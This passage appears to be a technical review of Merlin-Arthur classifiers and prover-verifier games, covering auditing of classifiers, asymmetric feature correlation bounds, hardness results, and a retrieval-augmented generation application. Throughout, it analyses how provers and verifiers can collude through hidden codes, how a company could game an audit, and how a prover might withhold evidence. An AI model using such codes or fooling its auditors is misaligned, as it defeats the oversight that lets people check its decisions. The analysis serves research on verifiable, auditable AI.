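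A subtler proxy would be harder to recognise. If the dataset included membership of a sports club whose members were nearly all men, a certificate based on membership would be just as precise as one based on "husband", but an inspector would have to know about the club to recognise the proxy.

### An auditor with their own Morgana

Wäldchen and colleagues propose that regulators could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, for example in hiring. A company's past decisions would serve as the correct answers. An auditor would supply their own Morgana and measure how often it fools Arthur. If it rarely does, Merlin's certificates are the real basis for the decisions, and the auditor can check them for race, sex and close substitutes.

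The auditor doesn't have to trust the company's account of how it trained Arthur, but does rely on their own search for certificates that fool Arthur. When a certificate is one column out of 11, they can try every certificate for every record. Trying all 3,432 ways to choose seven columns out of 14 is also feasible. But suppose that exactly one of those selections fools Arthur for each record, so that Arthur's true soundness is zero. If the auditor saves time by trying only 100 selections at random per record, they would find the weakness in about 3 per cent of the records and report a soundness of 97 per cent.

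Nobody can try every selection of pixels from a photograph. There, the proposal requires that Morgana finds misleading certificates about as often as Merlin finds convincing ones, in inputs that contain them. Wäldchen and colleagues consider this realistic as long as Morgana's algorithm is at least as powerful as Merlin's. They also construct an exception, in which the same search is easy for Merlin and practically impossible for Morgana:

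- Every picture in class A has exactly k lit pixels, and their brightness adds up to a fixed number s.
- For every picture in class A, class B has one that contains the same k lit pixels and many others.
- Merlin sends all k lit pixels from an A picture, and any k + 1 lit pixels from a B picture.
- Arthur answers "A" if the brightness adds up to s, and "B" if there are k + 1 pixels.

Arthur is always right. But each certificate for class A also occurs in a picture from class B, so its precision is only 50 per cent. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find k pixels in a B picture that add up to s. This is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard, so no known efficient method solves every case. Merlin doesn't have to search, because an A picture has only k lit pixels to send.

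Wäldchen and colleagues expect real data to behave better than this. That is plausible when a company trains its classifier in good faith, but a company that wants to pass an audit has a reason to look for exceptions.

An auditor with access to Merlin could narrow the gap by collecting the certificates that Merlin sends for men and searching for them in the records of women. This targets the right certificates, because Morgana only has to find ones that Merlin would also use. The search works well when certificates recur, as census entries do, but badly for large pieces of photographs, which almost never recur.

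### Named concepts instead of pixels

Even an honest selection of pixels can be hard for a person to understand, so *Neural Concept Verifier* applies the same game to named concepts instead. For photographs, it uses CLIP, a model that measures how well text fits an image. CLIP scores each photograph against 10,000 common words and two-word phrases from image captions. Merlin and Morgana each select 32 of these concepts, and Arthur sees only the scores of the selected concepts. CLIP stays frozen throughout, so training can't adapt its scores to a code.

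The experiments use three sets of photographs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, ImageNet has 1,000, and COCOLogic defines its classes by logical rules about what a picture contains. They also use two sets of computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes, CLEVR-Hans3 and CLEVR-Hans7. For these scenes, another pretrained model describes the objects in 64 entries, and Merlin sends 12 of them.

The table compares the concept version with a Merlin-Arthur classifier that selects pixels. Each cell gives completeness, then soundness, in per cent:

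| Dataset | Pixels | Concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLEVR-Hans3 | 96.6 / 99.99 | 98.9 / 100.00 |
| CLEVR-Hans7 | 97.6 / 99.88 | 97.9 / 100.00 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.3 / 96.31 | 83.3 / 99.99 |
| ImageNet | 35.1 / 99.65 | 67.0 / 99.94 |
| COCOLogic | 42.6 / 97.70 | 75.4 / 97.87 |

The pixel version's results on CIFAR-100 show that soundness means little by itself. Arthur was almost never fooled but could rarely name the class, and a verifier that always abstains would have perfect soundness. Arthur also had little information, since Merlin could send only 32 of the 1,024 pixels in each picture.

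Much of the concept version's completeness comes from CLIP. With all 10,000 scores and no provers, the same kind of verifier reached 86.0 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 77.1 per cent on ImageNet. Playing the game with 32 concepts lowered the result by about three points on CIFAR-100 and ten on ImageNet.

When γ was zero, so that Arthur never trained on Morgana's selections, completeness stayed high but soundness fell to 37.9 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 10.4 per cent on ImageNet. The low soundness doesn't prove that Merlin and Arthur had developed a code, because training without Morgana doesn't reward Arthur for answering "Don't know", and on ImageNet there are 999 possible wrong answers for each image.

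A test on the shape scenes shows the same limit as the relationship column. In CLEVR-Hans3, a version of this data, irrelevant details such as the colour grey go with a particular class during training but not in the test. The concept version scored 94.2 per cent, slightly less than the 95.0 per cent of a similar network without provers. After 105 training pictures without the misleading link were added, the concept version scored 97.1 per cent and the other network 94.8. The gain makes sense, because Morgana can discredit a grey cube only if some picture of another class contains one.

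### What concept scores can leak

Choosing 32 concepts out of 10,000 can carry up to about 307 bits, and naming one of 1,000 classes takes only ten bits, so the choice alone could encode the class. Morgana discourages such codes by selecting the same 32 concepts for pictures of other classes.

CLIP represents each picture and each phrase as a list of several hundred numbers, and a score measures how similar a picture's list is to a phrase's. A certificate with 32 scores therefore gives Arthur 32 measurements of the picture's list, whatever the phrases mean. Arthur might recognise a candle from the exact scores of words that have nothing to do with candles. The concepts Merlin selected most often for ImageNet's "candle" class include "candle" and "advent", but also "yen" and "cover".

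Morgana can't stop this leak, because the scores really depend on the class. Measuring precision can't reveal it either, because a set of 32 unrounded scores will occur in only one photograph of a dataset, so the measured precision is 100 per cent whichever concepts Merlin selects. *Neural Concept Verifier* therefore uses the precision guarantee to motivate the design and doesn't measure it on photographs. Rounding every score to "present" or "absent" and retraining would show how much Arthur relies on the decimals.

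The concept list also includes the names of some of the classes, such as "crate" and "candle". The paper correctly replies that Merlin receives only scores, never the label. But a high score for "candle" mostly means that CLIP has already recognised a candle, and it doesn't explain how. This moves the unexplained part of the decision from Arthur to CLIP, though it isn't collusion.

The soundness figures also need some caution because, as the paper acknowledges, they measure robustness against the network that played Morgana in training. Such networks can stop improving once Arthur is hard to fool. Attacking the finished Arthur with an optimiser, as in the auditing proposal, would be a better test.

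### Merlin and Morgana edit a document

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) applies the game to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. The language model is Arthur. It should answer if the documents contain the evidence and decline if they don't.

The method hides one sentence (or word) at a time from the language model's attention and records how the probability of the correct answer changes. Merlin then hides the sentences whose absence most increases that probability, and Morgana hides those whose absence makes a wrong answer most likely. Arthur trains on both edited versions and on the original, but neither prover is a trained network.

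On three sets of questions, this reduced wrong answers to Morgana's versions by 2 to 50 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, with about the same accuracy on the original documents. *Bounding Hallucinations*, Parcalabescu's 2026 company post about the same project, reports a reduction of 18 to 20 points, based on five sets of questions and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

The post also defines soundness more strictly. When Morgana has hidden the evidence, the paper lets Arthur either decline or answer correctly, but the post requires Arthur to decline, because a model that still answers correctly is probably remembering the answer from earlier training. The paper's loss even rewards such answers, since it is lowest when Arthur splits its probability equally between the correct answer and declining.

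Morgana here removes the evidence that Arthur relies on and tests Arthur on what is left. This is closer to the complement control of Yu and colleagues than to what Morgana does with the boat pictures, where it looks for Merlin's evidence in an input of another class.

The difference matters if Arthur starts out answering from a familiar heading and ignoring the sentence that settles the question. Merlin will tend to keep the heading, because hiding it lowers the probability of the correct answer. Morgana will tend to hide the heading and may leave the decisive sentence in place. Arthur would then learn to answer when it sees the heading and to decline when it sees the decisive sentence without it. A capable language model probably starts out relying on better evidence, but if it doesn't, nothing in how the sentences are chosen corrects that.

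Arthur might also learn to recognise traces of the hiding instead of checking for evidence. Parcalabescu describes a test on unedited documents that is evidence against this. It has 100 legal questions about a German hydrogen pipeline, 22 of which can't be settled from the case file. An internal model with 30 billion parameters declined to answer 20 of the 22 after Merlin-Arthur training, compared with 11 after standard training on the same data. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 each declined 16, and Claude Opus 5 declined 6.

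The Merlin-Arthur model had trained on very different data, so its caution carried over to a new task. But all the questions concern one project, and each model answered each question only once. A model can also do well on the 22 questions by declining too often. The trained model gave only five wrong verdicts on all 100 questions, but declining also lowers that number.

The paper and the post both use completeness and soundness to calculate a score for how much information in the answer must have come from the document. They count only questions that Arthur answers correctly with the original text. The score is at least 0.3 on every dataset in the paper, and between 0.55 and 0.6 in most of the settings in the post.

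A weak Morgana makes this score too high, because it fools Arthur less often and Arthur then looks sounder than it is. Parcalabescu is wrong to argue that a weak Morgana can only make the score too pessimistic. In Deiseroth and colleagues' formula, error rates of 10 per cent for both completeness and soundness give a score of 0.28. If a stronger Morgana could fool the same Arthur 20 per cent of the time, the score would be 0.14.

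## Uninformative evidence that passes the adversary's test

A weak Morgana makes Arthur look sounder than it is. But even a Morgana that finds every misleading certificate can leave a code in place if the dataset has an unlucky structure. Wäldchen and colleagues show this with 14 pictures in two classes:

- Class A has six pictures of a single fruit, each a different one, and one picture of six fish.
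- Class B has six pictures of a single fish, each a different one, and one picture of all six fruits.

The fish and fruit in the two crowded pictures are the same ones as in the single pictures. Merlin may send one item. It sends a fruit from class A and a fish from class B whenever it can, and Arthur answers "A" to any fruit and "B" to any fish.

This works for the 12 pictures with a single item. It fails for the class A picture of six fish, because Merlin has no fruit to send and Morgana can send a fish. It fails in the same way for the class B picture of six fruits. In each class, completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or about 86 per cent.

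Yet the certificates are uninformative. Two pictures contain the apple, one in each class, so its precision is 50 per cent. The same is true of each of the other 11 items.

The sea patch also had a precision of 50 per cent, but Morgana could find sea in every picture of an island. Here, only one class B picture in seven contains fruit. All six fruits are in that picture, so accepting all of them lowers Arthur's soundness no more than accepting one.

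An apple is uninformative about the class, even though most pictures with fruit belong to class A. Six of the seven pictures with fruit are in class A, so the statement "this picture contains a fruit" has a precision of 86 per cent. The more specific statement "this picture contains an apple" has a precision of only 50 per cent. Someone who knows that Merlin chose the apple can guess the class more accurately, because when the picture is the crowded one, Merlin will usually send a different fruit. Merlin is therefore encoding under the definition by Puli and colleagues.

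### Asymmetric feature correlation

Wäldchen and colleagues call the property behind this asymmetric feature correlation, written κ. One calculates it as follows:

1. Choose a class and a set F of certificates, for example class A and the six fruits.
2. Keep only the pictures that contain at least one certificate from F. That leaves six in class A and one in class B.
3. For each certificate z in F, work out what share of the remaining pictures contain it, separately for each class. For the apple, this is 1/6 in class A and 1 in class B.
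4. Divide the share in the other class by the share in the chosen class:

κ(z, F) = P(x contains z | x is in the other class and contains something from F) / P(x contains z | x is in the chosen class and contains something from F).

5. Take the highest ratio in each remaining picture of the chosen class, and average these.

κ is the highest average for any choice of class and F. Every fruit has a ratio of 6, and no other choice gives a higher average, so κ is 6.

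κ measures how much more informative a set of certificates looks than its individual members. Fruit of some kind is six times as common in class A as in class B, even though each particular fruit is equally common in both.

Training with Morgana wouldn't remove this code either. For the sea patch, "boat" stopped being Arthur's most likely answer once γ, the weight on soundness, was above 0.5. For the fruit, the same loss gives a threshold of 6/7, because Arthur sees six class A pictures for every misleading one. At γ = 0.67, the value in the census experiment, Arthur would still answer "A" when shown an apple with a probability of about 0.75.

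The code depends on Merlin being limited to small certificates. If a certificate could cover two places in the picture, an apple next to an empty space would occur only in class A.

### A guarantee for most of the data

Wäldchen and colleagues prove a min-max theorem that holds for any two-class dataset, whatever its κ. Arthur fails on a picture if Merlin can't get the right answer from him or Morgana can get the wrong one. For a fixed Merlin strategy, ε_M is the share of pictures on which the best possible Arthur fails against the best possible Morgana. By the theorem, Merlin's certificates have 100 per cent precision on some subset containing at least 1 − ε_M of the data.

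The proof is short:

1. Take the best Arthur and remove every picture on which it fails.
2. Suppose that Merlin's certificate for one of the remaining pictures also occurs in a remaining picture of the other class.
3. Arthur accepts this certificate, since Merlin succeeds with it.
4. Morgana could then send it from the picture of the other class and fool Arthur. But step 1 removed all such pictures, so this can't happen.

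In the example, ε_M is 1/7 and the subset consists of the 12 single pictures. Among these, the apple occurs only in class A.

The theorem can't be simplified to guarantee a precision of at least 1 − ε_M on the whole dataset, because here that bound would be 86 per cent and the true precision is 50. The few pictures that the theorem removes can account for the whole shortfall. With 99 kinds of fruit and 99 kinds of fish, there would be 200 pictures, and removing two of them would raise the precision from 50 to 100 per cent. Someone who sees only the certificate can't tell whether it came from one of those two pictures.

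### A bound for all of the data

A guarantee for the whole dataset has to include κ. Write ε_c for the completeness error and ε_s for the soundness error, each taken from the class where it is worse. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that if the two classes are equally common, Merlin's average precision is at least

1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/α).

Here α, the relative success rate, measures how good Morgana is compared with Merlin. (For unequal classes the formula has one more constant.)

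The bound comes from comparing how common the certificates with which Merlin succeeds for class A are in each class. At least 1 − ε_c of class A contains one of these certificates. If Morgana is perfect, so that α is 1, at most ε_s of class B does, because otherwise she would succeed more often. As a set, the certificates are therefore at most ε_s/(1 − ε_c) times as common in class B as in class A. For single certificates, this ratio can be up to κ times as high on average. The fraction in the formula converts the ratio into a share of wrong pictures. The bound then subtracts ε_c because Merlin's certificates could be completely misleading wherever he fails.

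In the fish and fruit data, both errors are 1/7, κ is 6 and α is 1. The bound is 6/7 − 1/2, or about 0.36. This is correct but useless, because a certificate with no information has a precision of 0.5. An auditor who assumed that κ was 1 would certify 0.71, which is false. The mistake gets worse as the dataset grows:

| Kinds of fruit (and of fish) | Completeness and soundness | Certified with the correct κ | Certified with κ = 1 | True precision |
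| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

With the correct κ, the bound approaches the true value as the dataset grows, so no better formula in these quantities is possible for large κ.

The bound covers average precision, but a person usually reads one certificate at a time. Wäldchen and colleagues use Markov's inequality to limit the share of certificates with low precision. If the average precision is 0.99, for example, at least 90 per cent of Merlin's certificates have a precision of 0.9 or more.

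All of these figures describe the dataset, which may not resemble the world. In PASCAL VOC, a well-known collection of photographs, water is a strong sign of a boat because few of the pictures show water without one. A patch of water could therefore pass every test on this data. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of the bound for biased data. They see it as useful because a strange certificate that passes either is informative or shows where the dataset may be biased.

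### Morgana's relative success rate

Among the pictures that contain a certificate with which Merlin succeeds for class A, Merlin convinces Arthur of "A" in some share of those in class A, and Morgana does so in some share of those in class B. Dividing Morgana's share by Merlin's gives the ratio for class A. The ratio for class B is calculated the same way with the classes swapped, and α is the lower of the two.

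In the fish and fruit data both always succeed, so α is 1. The auditor who tried only 100 of the 3,432 selections per record has an α of about 0.03 and measures a soundness error of about 3 per cent. Dividing by α gives 100 per cent, and even with κ = 1 and perfect completeness the bound certifies only 0.5. So the formula does correct for a weak Morgana, provided that the auditor knows how weak it is. (For random search, Wäldchen and colleagues give a lower limit on α of K/n, for n tries among K certificates. This is upside down, as more tries should raise α.)

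### How large the correlation can be

Nobody knows how to calculate κ for a complex dataset, because that would mean checking every possible set of certificates. But Wäldchen and colleagues prove that κ is at most the number of different certificates that one input can contain, which is six in the fish and fruit example.

| Certificate | Ceiling on κ |
| --- | --- |
| One column of an 11-column census table | 11 |
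| An 8 × 8 square from a 28 × 28 image | 441 |
| Any set of pixels from a 28 × 28 image | 2⁷⁸⁴ |

Even the lowest of these is too high to be of much use. At the census experiment's minimum soundness of 90 per cent, with perfect completeness and κ at its ceiling of 11, the bound guarantees a precision of only 0.48. An auditor of such a table doesn't need the bound anyway, because entries recur often enough to count how many men and women share each one. An auditor does need it for the 8 × 8 squares, but with a completeness of 99 per cent and κ at its ceiling for those squares, Arthur would need a soundness of about 99.98 per cent for the bound to guarantee a precision of 0.9.

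*Neural Concept Verifier* acknowledges that in general one can't estimate κ or α from data, and it doesn't calculate the bound for any of its datasets. For α, it relies on Merlin and Morgana having the same architecture. It suggests that κ is at most the number of concepts in a certificate, which would be 32 for photographs. This looks like a mistake, because the paper treats the whole set of 32 concept scores as one certificate, and each photograph contains about 2³⁰⁷ such sets.

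An example by Wäldchen and colleagues shows why the difference matters. One class has a single image with ten red pixels, and the other has every image in which exactly five of those ten pixels are red. If Merlin sends five red pixels as a certificate, each image in the second class contains one such certificate, and the image with ten red pixels contains all 252. κ is therefore 252, although a certificate has only five pixels.

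### The bound on handwritten digits

Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, using only 2s and 4s in one experiment and only 6s and 9s in another. Small pieces of these images recur often enough that the researchers could measure precision directly. For each certificate Merlin sent, they searched the dataset for other images containing the same pixels and counted how many showed the same digit. One certificate from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16 images, all of them 2s.

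The experiments covered several ways of building the provers, with training repeated ten times. The bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large certificates but far below for very small ones.

One reason is that Arthur tends to answer "Don't know" for one of the digits when it sees only a few pixels. In the extreme case, it recognises every 4 and answers "Don't know" to every 2. Completeness in the worse class is then zero, so the bound gives no guarantee, even if the certificates for 4s are perfect. Wäldchen and colleagues suggest training Arthur to keep completeness equal in the two classes.

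The bound was also loose when Merlin was a neural network and Morgana an optimiser. Merlin had to apply what it had learned from the training images, while Morgana could search each test image directly. The bound was tightest when both provers used the same method.

Wäldchen and colleagues had assumed that κ and 1/α are small constants, and they take the result as evidence for this. The evidence for κ is weak. When both errors are 1 per cent, the bound is 0.98 for κ = 1 and 0.94 for κ = 5. If Merlin's certificates are nearly always right, they satisfy both bounds, so the test can't distinguish the two values.

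The proof also uses only the certificates that Merlin actually sends, whereas κ is the worst case over all possible sets. The experiment is good evidence that these Merlins did not exploit a large correlation, but it doesn't show that the digits contain none.

### Other defences miss the same code

Complement control, which trains a third model to predict the class from what the prover leaves out, has the same weakness. When the prover sends the only item in a picture, nothing remains but a gap. If fruit and fish occupy the same places, the gap doesn't reveal the class, so the third model has nothing to base its prediction on. It still classifies the two crowded pictures correctly, because five fish or five fruits remain.

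The verifier is therefore right on 12 of the 14 pictures, and the third model is right on about eight. With 99 kinds of each item, the verifier would be right 99 per cent of the time and the third model 50.5 per cent. This is nearly ideal by the standards of complement control, since the evidence seems to predict the class and the rest of the picture doesn't.

Wäldchen and colleagues also describe a code in film reviews that defeats complement control without any asymmetric correlation. These four reviews have the same structure as theirs:

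| Review | Label | Selected words | Remaining words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The film was good | Positive | good | The film was … |
| The film was bad | Negative | bad | The film was … |
| The film was not good | Negative | The … good | … film was not … |
| The film was not bad | Positive | The … bad | … film was not … |

The prover uses "The" as a code for "not". It makes a different selection for each review, so the verifier can always be right. The remaining words are the same for one positive and one negative review, so the third model does no better than chance. But the words in each selection also occur in one review of each kind, so each selection's precision is 50 per cent. The prover never sends "not", which is a control-flow feature here.

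Morgana would break this code at once by sending "good" from "The film was not good". Wäldchen and colleagues present the problem as an obstacle to proving a guarantee. They don't expect it to be common in practice, and they think a different objective might fix complement control.

They construct a third dataset to defeat debate, a setup in which Arthur sees both Merlin's and Morgana's certificates for an input before answering. Each input is a pair of neighbouring numbers. In one class the smaller number is odd, as in 3 and 4, and in the other it is even, as in 2 and 3. Every number therefore occurs once in each class, except at the ends of the sequence. Merlin always sends the smaller number, and Arthur checks whether the smallest number it has received is odd or even.

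Morgana can't change the answer by adding anything, because Arthur already has the smaller number. But in the Merlin-Arthur game, Arthur has to judge each certificate by itself, so Morgana could send only the 3 from the pair 2 and 3 and make Arthur give the wrong answer.

### How hard it is to find a deceptive set

If one can't rule out a large κ, the next best thing is to show that a dishonest pair can't find the certificates that exploit it. Wäldchen's 2023 paper takes this approach. It considers one class at a time and treats the dataset as a graph in which an edge joins each input to every certificate it contains. A dishonest Merlin and Arthur try to make the average precision as low as possible while keeping their completeness and soundness errors within given limits against a perfect Morgana.

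Wäldchen proves that this problem is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm solves it for every dataset. The proof shows that anyone who could solve it could also solve a known hard problem called densest k-subgraph. In that problem, one has a network of friendships and must choose k people with as many friendships among them as possible. The proof turns the network into a dataset:

1. For each person, add one input outside the class.
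2. For each friendship, add two inputs inside the class.
3. For each friendship, add an honest certificate that only its two in-class inputs contain. Its precision is 100 per cent.
4. For each friendship, add a deceptive certificate that its two in-class inputs and the two friends' inputs contain. Its precision is 50 per cent.
5. Require perfect completeness, and allow Morgana to succeed on at most k of the inputs outside the class.

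Arthur now has to accept every certificate Merlin sends. Each deceptive certificate lets Morgana succeed on the inputs of two friends. Merlin can therefore use deceptive certificates only for friendships within some group of k people, and precision is lowest when that group has the most friendships.

For example, suppose Ann, Bea and Cal are all friends, Dev is friends only with Cal, and k is 3. The four friendships give eight in-class inputs. If Merlin picks Ann, Bea and Cal, it can use deceptive certificates for three friendships, and the average precision is 62.5 per cent. If it picks Bea, Cal and Dev, it can use them for only two, and the average precision is 75 per cent. With four people one can check every group, but the number of groups grows very quickly.

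Wäldchen shows that even an approximate solution is hard for a dishonest pair to find if the Dense-vs-Random conjecture is true. Roughly, the conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can distinguish a random network from one that hides an unusually dense group. The shortfall is the amount by which average precision falls below 100 per cent. If the conjecture is true and there are m certificates, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a shortfall within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the largest possible one.

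The exponent comes from the known result for densest k-subgraph, which has a factor of about n^(1/4) for n people. The construction creates two certificates per friendship, so m is at most about n², and n^(1/4) becomes m^(1/8).

A company facing an audit would more likely fix a low precision and then try to make Arthur as sound as possible. Wäldchen shows that, under a stronger form of the conjecture, this version of the problem is hard to approximate within a factor of about m^(1/4).

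Both assumptions remain unproved. Maier (2026), in *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*, reports that hundreds of computer-checked lemmas have not brought P versus NP any closer to an answer. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026 that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that researchers had long regarded as a warm-up for it. Recent work on dense subgraphs still relies on such conjectures. *Constant-Factor Local Approximation for Bipartite Densest Subgraph* (2026), for example, assumes that it is hard to detect a group of nodes, all connected to one another, hidden in a random network.

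### What worst-case hardness leaves open

Suppose both assumptions are true. The factor of m^(1/8) grows slowly, from about 3 for 10,000 certificates to 10 for 100 million. These figures only give a sense of scale, because the theorem describes growth rather than exact values at particular sizes. If the lowest possible precision is 50 per cent, the largest shortfall from 100 per cent is 50 points. An efficient algorithm that got within a factor of 3 of that shortfall would bring precision down to about 83 per cent without contradicting the theorem.

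Wäldchen points out that the result does not guarantee that the true precision is close to what completeness and soundness suggest. In examples like the fish and fruit, the two shortfalls can differ by a factor that grows in proportion to m, much faster than m^(1/8). The paper still concludes that Merlin's certificates will be "far from uninformative". That doesn't follow, because an NP-hard problem can still be easy for some datasets, such as the fish and fruit data, where anyone can find the code.

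Wäldchen also acknowledges that training a classifier is NP-hard in the worst case, yet people train classifiers every day. Wäldchen therefore calls for an average-case result, which would require knowing what the graphs of real datasets look like.

Wäldchen and colleagues also argue that Merlin and Arthur have to learn their code from training data and use it on new inputs, which rules out sets of certificates that happen to work only on the training data. The datasets in the hardness proof would fail for this reason alone, because each certificate belongs to one friendship and doesn't help with the next. A code that works on new inputs needs certificates with something in common, such as all being fruit. Neural networks are good at learning such categories, so training is most likely to find codes of this kind, and the hardness proof is least reassuring about them.

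Real data could contain a code of this kind. A dataset might have 500 recipes that each name one of 100 cheeses, with five recipes per cheese, and 500 other documents, five of which are price lists that name every cheese. "Brie" occurs in five recipes and five price lists, so its precision is 50 per cent. If Arthur accepts any cheese name as evidence of a recipe, it recognises every recipe, and Morgana can fool it on only five of the 500 other documents. Training would then do little to push Merlin towards better evidence. Under the Merlin-Arthur loss with γ = 0.67, Arthur would accept "brie" with a probability of about 0.98.

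An auditor could look for this by examining the inputs on which Morgana succeeds. In both examples, those inputs contain many of Merlin's certificates. A price list contains 100 of them and a recipe contains one, and the ratio of these numbers is κ for this set. The auditor can count certificates only if they recur, as words and table entries do.

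## Who moves first in a prover-verifier game

The Merlin-Arthur game needs two provers because Merlin only argues for the true class. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a single prover, which argues for the answer "yes" on every input, even when the correct answer is "no". The verifier's goal is to answer correctly. The prover therefore acts like Merlin when the correct answer is "yes", because its goal then matches the verifier's, and like Morgana when it is "no".

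Given an input x and the prover's message z, the verifier assigns a probability p to each possible answer. The verifier minimises the average of −log p(y | x, z), where y is the correct answer. The prover minimises the average of −log p(yes | x, z).

The outcome of the game depends on these losses and on whether one player commits to a strategy before the other. If both choose at once, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can lower its own loss by changing only its own strategy. If one player leads, the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower plays its best reply to the leader's strategy and the leader chooses that strategy with the reply in mind.

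### Sending a bit through a channel with blanks

Anil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy problem, the binary erasure channel. The input is a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and "yes" means that it is 1. The verifier sees only the prover's message. The prover may send "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if the bit is 0, but it can always send one of several blanks. So "1" is real evidence, like a boat's hull, while a blank, like a patch of sea, fits either answer.

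In the best protocol, the prover sends "1" whenever it can, and the verifier answers yes to "1" and no to everything else. This is a Nash equilibrium because the verifier is always right and the prover can't do better on the zeros.

A code made of blanks is not an equilibrium. Suppose the prover sends the first blank for ones and the second for zeros, and the verifier has learned to read this code. The prover's objective is a yes on every input, so it would switch to sending the first blank for zeros too, and the blank would no longer distinguish ones from zeros. A prover that shared the verifier's loss would gain nothing by switching.

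However, the game also has a useless Nash equilibrium, in which the prover always sends the same blank message and the verifier answers 50/50 whatever it receives. The prover gains nothing by sending "1" because the verifier ignores it, and the verifier gains nothing by paying attention because the message never changes. Anil and colleagues call this the coordination problem.

Gradient descent provably reaches the good protocol from any start in which the prover sends every permitted message some of the time, provided that the verifier learns faster than the prover and its loss discourages complete certainty. A prover holding a 1 does better sending "1" than a blank, and a prover holding a 0 does better sending a blank than "0". Once the prover sends "1" for 90 per cent of the ones and a blank for 90 per cent of the zeros, a blank means 1 only 10 per cent of the time. The verifier then lowers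 its estimate that a blank means 1, which gives the prover a stronger incentive to send "1" when it can.

### Why a prover that moves first reveals nothing

Now suppose the prover commits first. If it commits to the good protocol, the verifier will answer no to every blank, and the prover's loss on the zeros is infinite. If it commits to sending a blank every time, the verifier's best reply is 50/50, and the prover's loss is one bit per input. The prover therefore chooses to reveal nothing. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic.

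This result depends on the logarithm in the prover's loss, which penalises a confident no much more than it rewards a confident yes. If the prover instead maximised the average probability of a yes, every strategy, from revealing everything to revealing nothing, would score 0.5, because half the bits are ones and the verifier's best reply is to give accurate probabilities.

The verifier adapts to the prover in both training analyses. In the simultaneous game, the prover treats the verifier as fixed at each step, while in the prover-first game it accounts for how the verifier will react. A prover that could predict its verifier's retraining would have an incentive to withhold evidence.

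If the verifier commits first, it has to assume that the prover will exploit any weakness. If it sometimes accepts a blank, the prover will send a blank for every zero. The verifier's best choice is to accept only "1", and the prover's best reply is to send "1" for every one.

Anil and colleagues also vary whether the players see the input before or after choosing their strategies, which gives eight games:

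| Order of play | Is every perfect proof system an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a perfect proof system? | What can go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier first, before seeing the input (2 games) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, before seeing the input | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover first, then verifier, then input | No | No | The prover reveals nothing |
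| Verifier chooses after seeing the input (4 games) | No | No | The verifier hard-codes one answer |

Papers that apply the game to language models, such as *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) and *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), also rely on the equilibrium in which the verifier moves first. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) puts the prover first, but the second mover is an opposing model rather than the verifier.

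Computing the gradients for a Stackelberg equilibrium takes a lot of computation. Anil and colleagues train the prover and verifier in alternation to seek a Nash equilibrium, then test whether the result is also a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Pointing to a plus sign

Their second task, FindThePlus, is closer to the choice of evidence in earlier sections. Each image is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue pixels that contains one 3 × 3 plus sign, and the question is whether the plus is blue. The verifier sees only four small windows of the image, whose positions it computes from 32 numbers sent by the prover. A linear classifier then answers from what the windows show.

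The message therefore affects the answer only through where the verifier looks, but that location could still serve as a code. If a window lies beyond the edge of the image, the verifier sees zeros whatever the image is, so a collaborative pair could agree that looking off the edge means "blue".

When the prover always argued for blue, the pair learned a sensible strategy. If the plus was blue, the prover sent its location, and one of the windows consistently showed the plus. If the plus was red, the prover pointed to whichever patch looked most convincing, and the verifier rejected it.

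A verifier that ignores the prover's messages early in training may never learn to use them, so Anil and colleagues first trained the prover to classify the images, up to an accuracy of about 80 per cent. Its first messages in the game then correlated with the label. In effect, the verifier starts with a code for the label, and the method relies on the game to replace that code with evidence. Training the prover to convergence before the game made the results worse.

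### Freezing the verifier

High accuracy during training doesn't show that the verifier checks anything. Even an adversarial prover can have what Anil and colleagues call a "tell", a feature of its messages that happens to differ between true and false claims. A verifier trained alongside this prover can learn the tell. This counts as collusion under the definition used here, even though the prover is trying to prevent it.

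The test they propose is to freeze the verifier and give the prover more resources. They do this in two ways:

1. They continue to train the prover against the frozen verifier. In the bit-sending task this took 500 steps.
2. They start from the prover's messages and optimise each one directly to make the verifier answer yes, using a powerful optimiser called L-BFGS.

A tell stops working under this pressure, because the prover can change its habits and the verifier can no longer follow.

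For comparison, they trained other verifiers with a fully collaborative prover, which always argued for the correct answer. All the frozen verifiers still answered yes to every true claim. Their soundness was very different:

| Task | Attack | Trained in the game | Trained with a collaborative prover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erasure channel | Further training of the prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel | Optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
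| FindThePlus | Further training of the prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| FindThePlus | Optimised messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

(Anil and colleagues head these columns "precision" but also call the figures "specificity", the share of false claims that the verifier rejects. Only specificity fits the numbers. A verifier that accepted everything would have a precision of 0.5 on balanced classes, not zero.)

The zeros show that the collaborative verifiers were useless against a dishonest prover, but they don't prove that the collaborative pairs used a code. The bit-sending task had 16 possible messages, most of them blanks. A collaborative pair might have used "0" and "1" honestly, so that the verifier never learned what to do with a blank. An attacker would then need only one blank that the verifier happens to accept.

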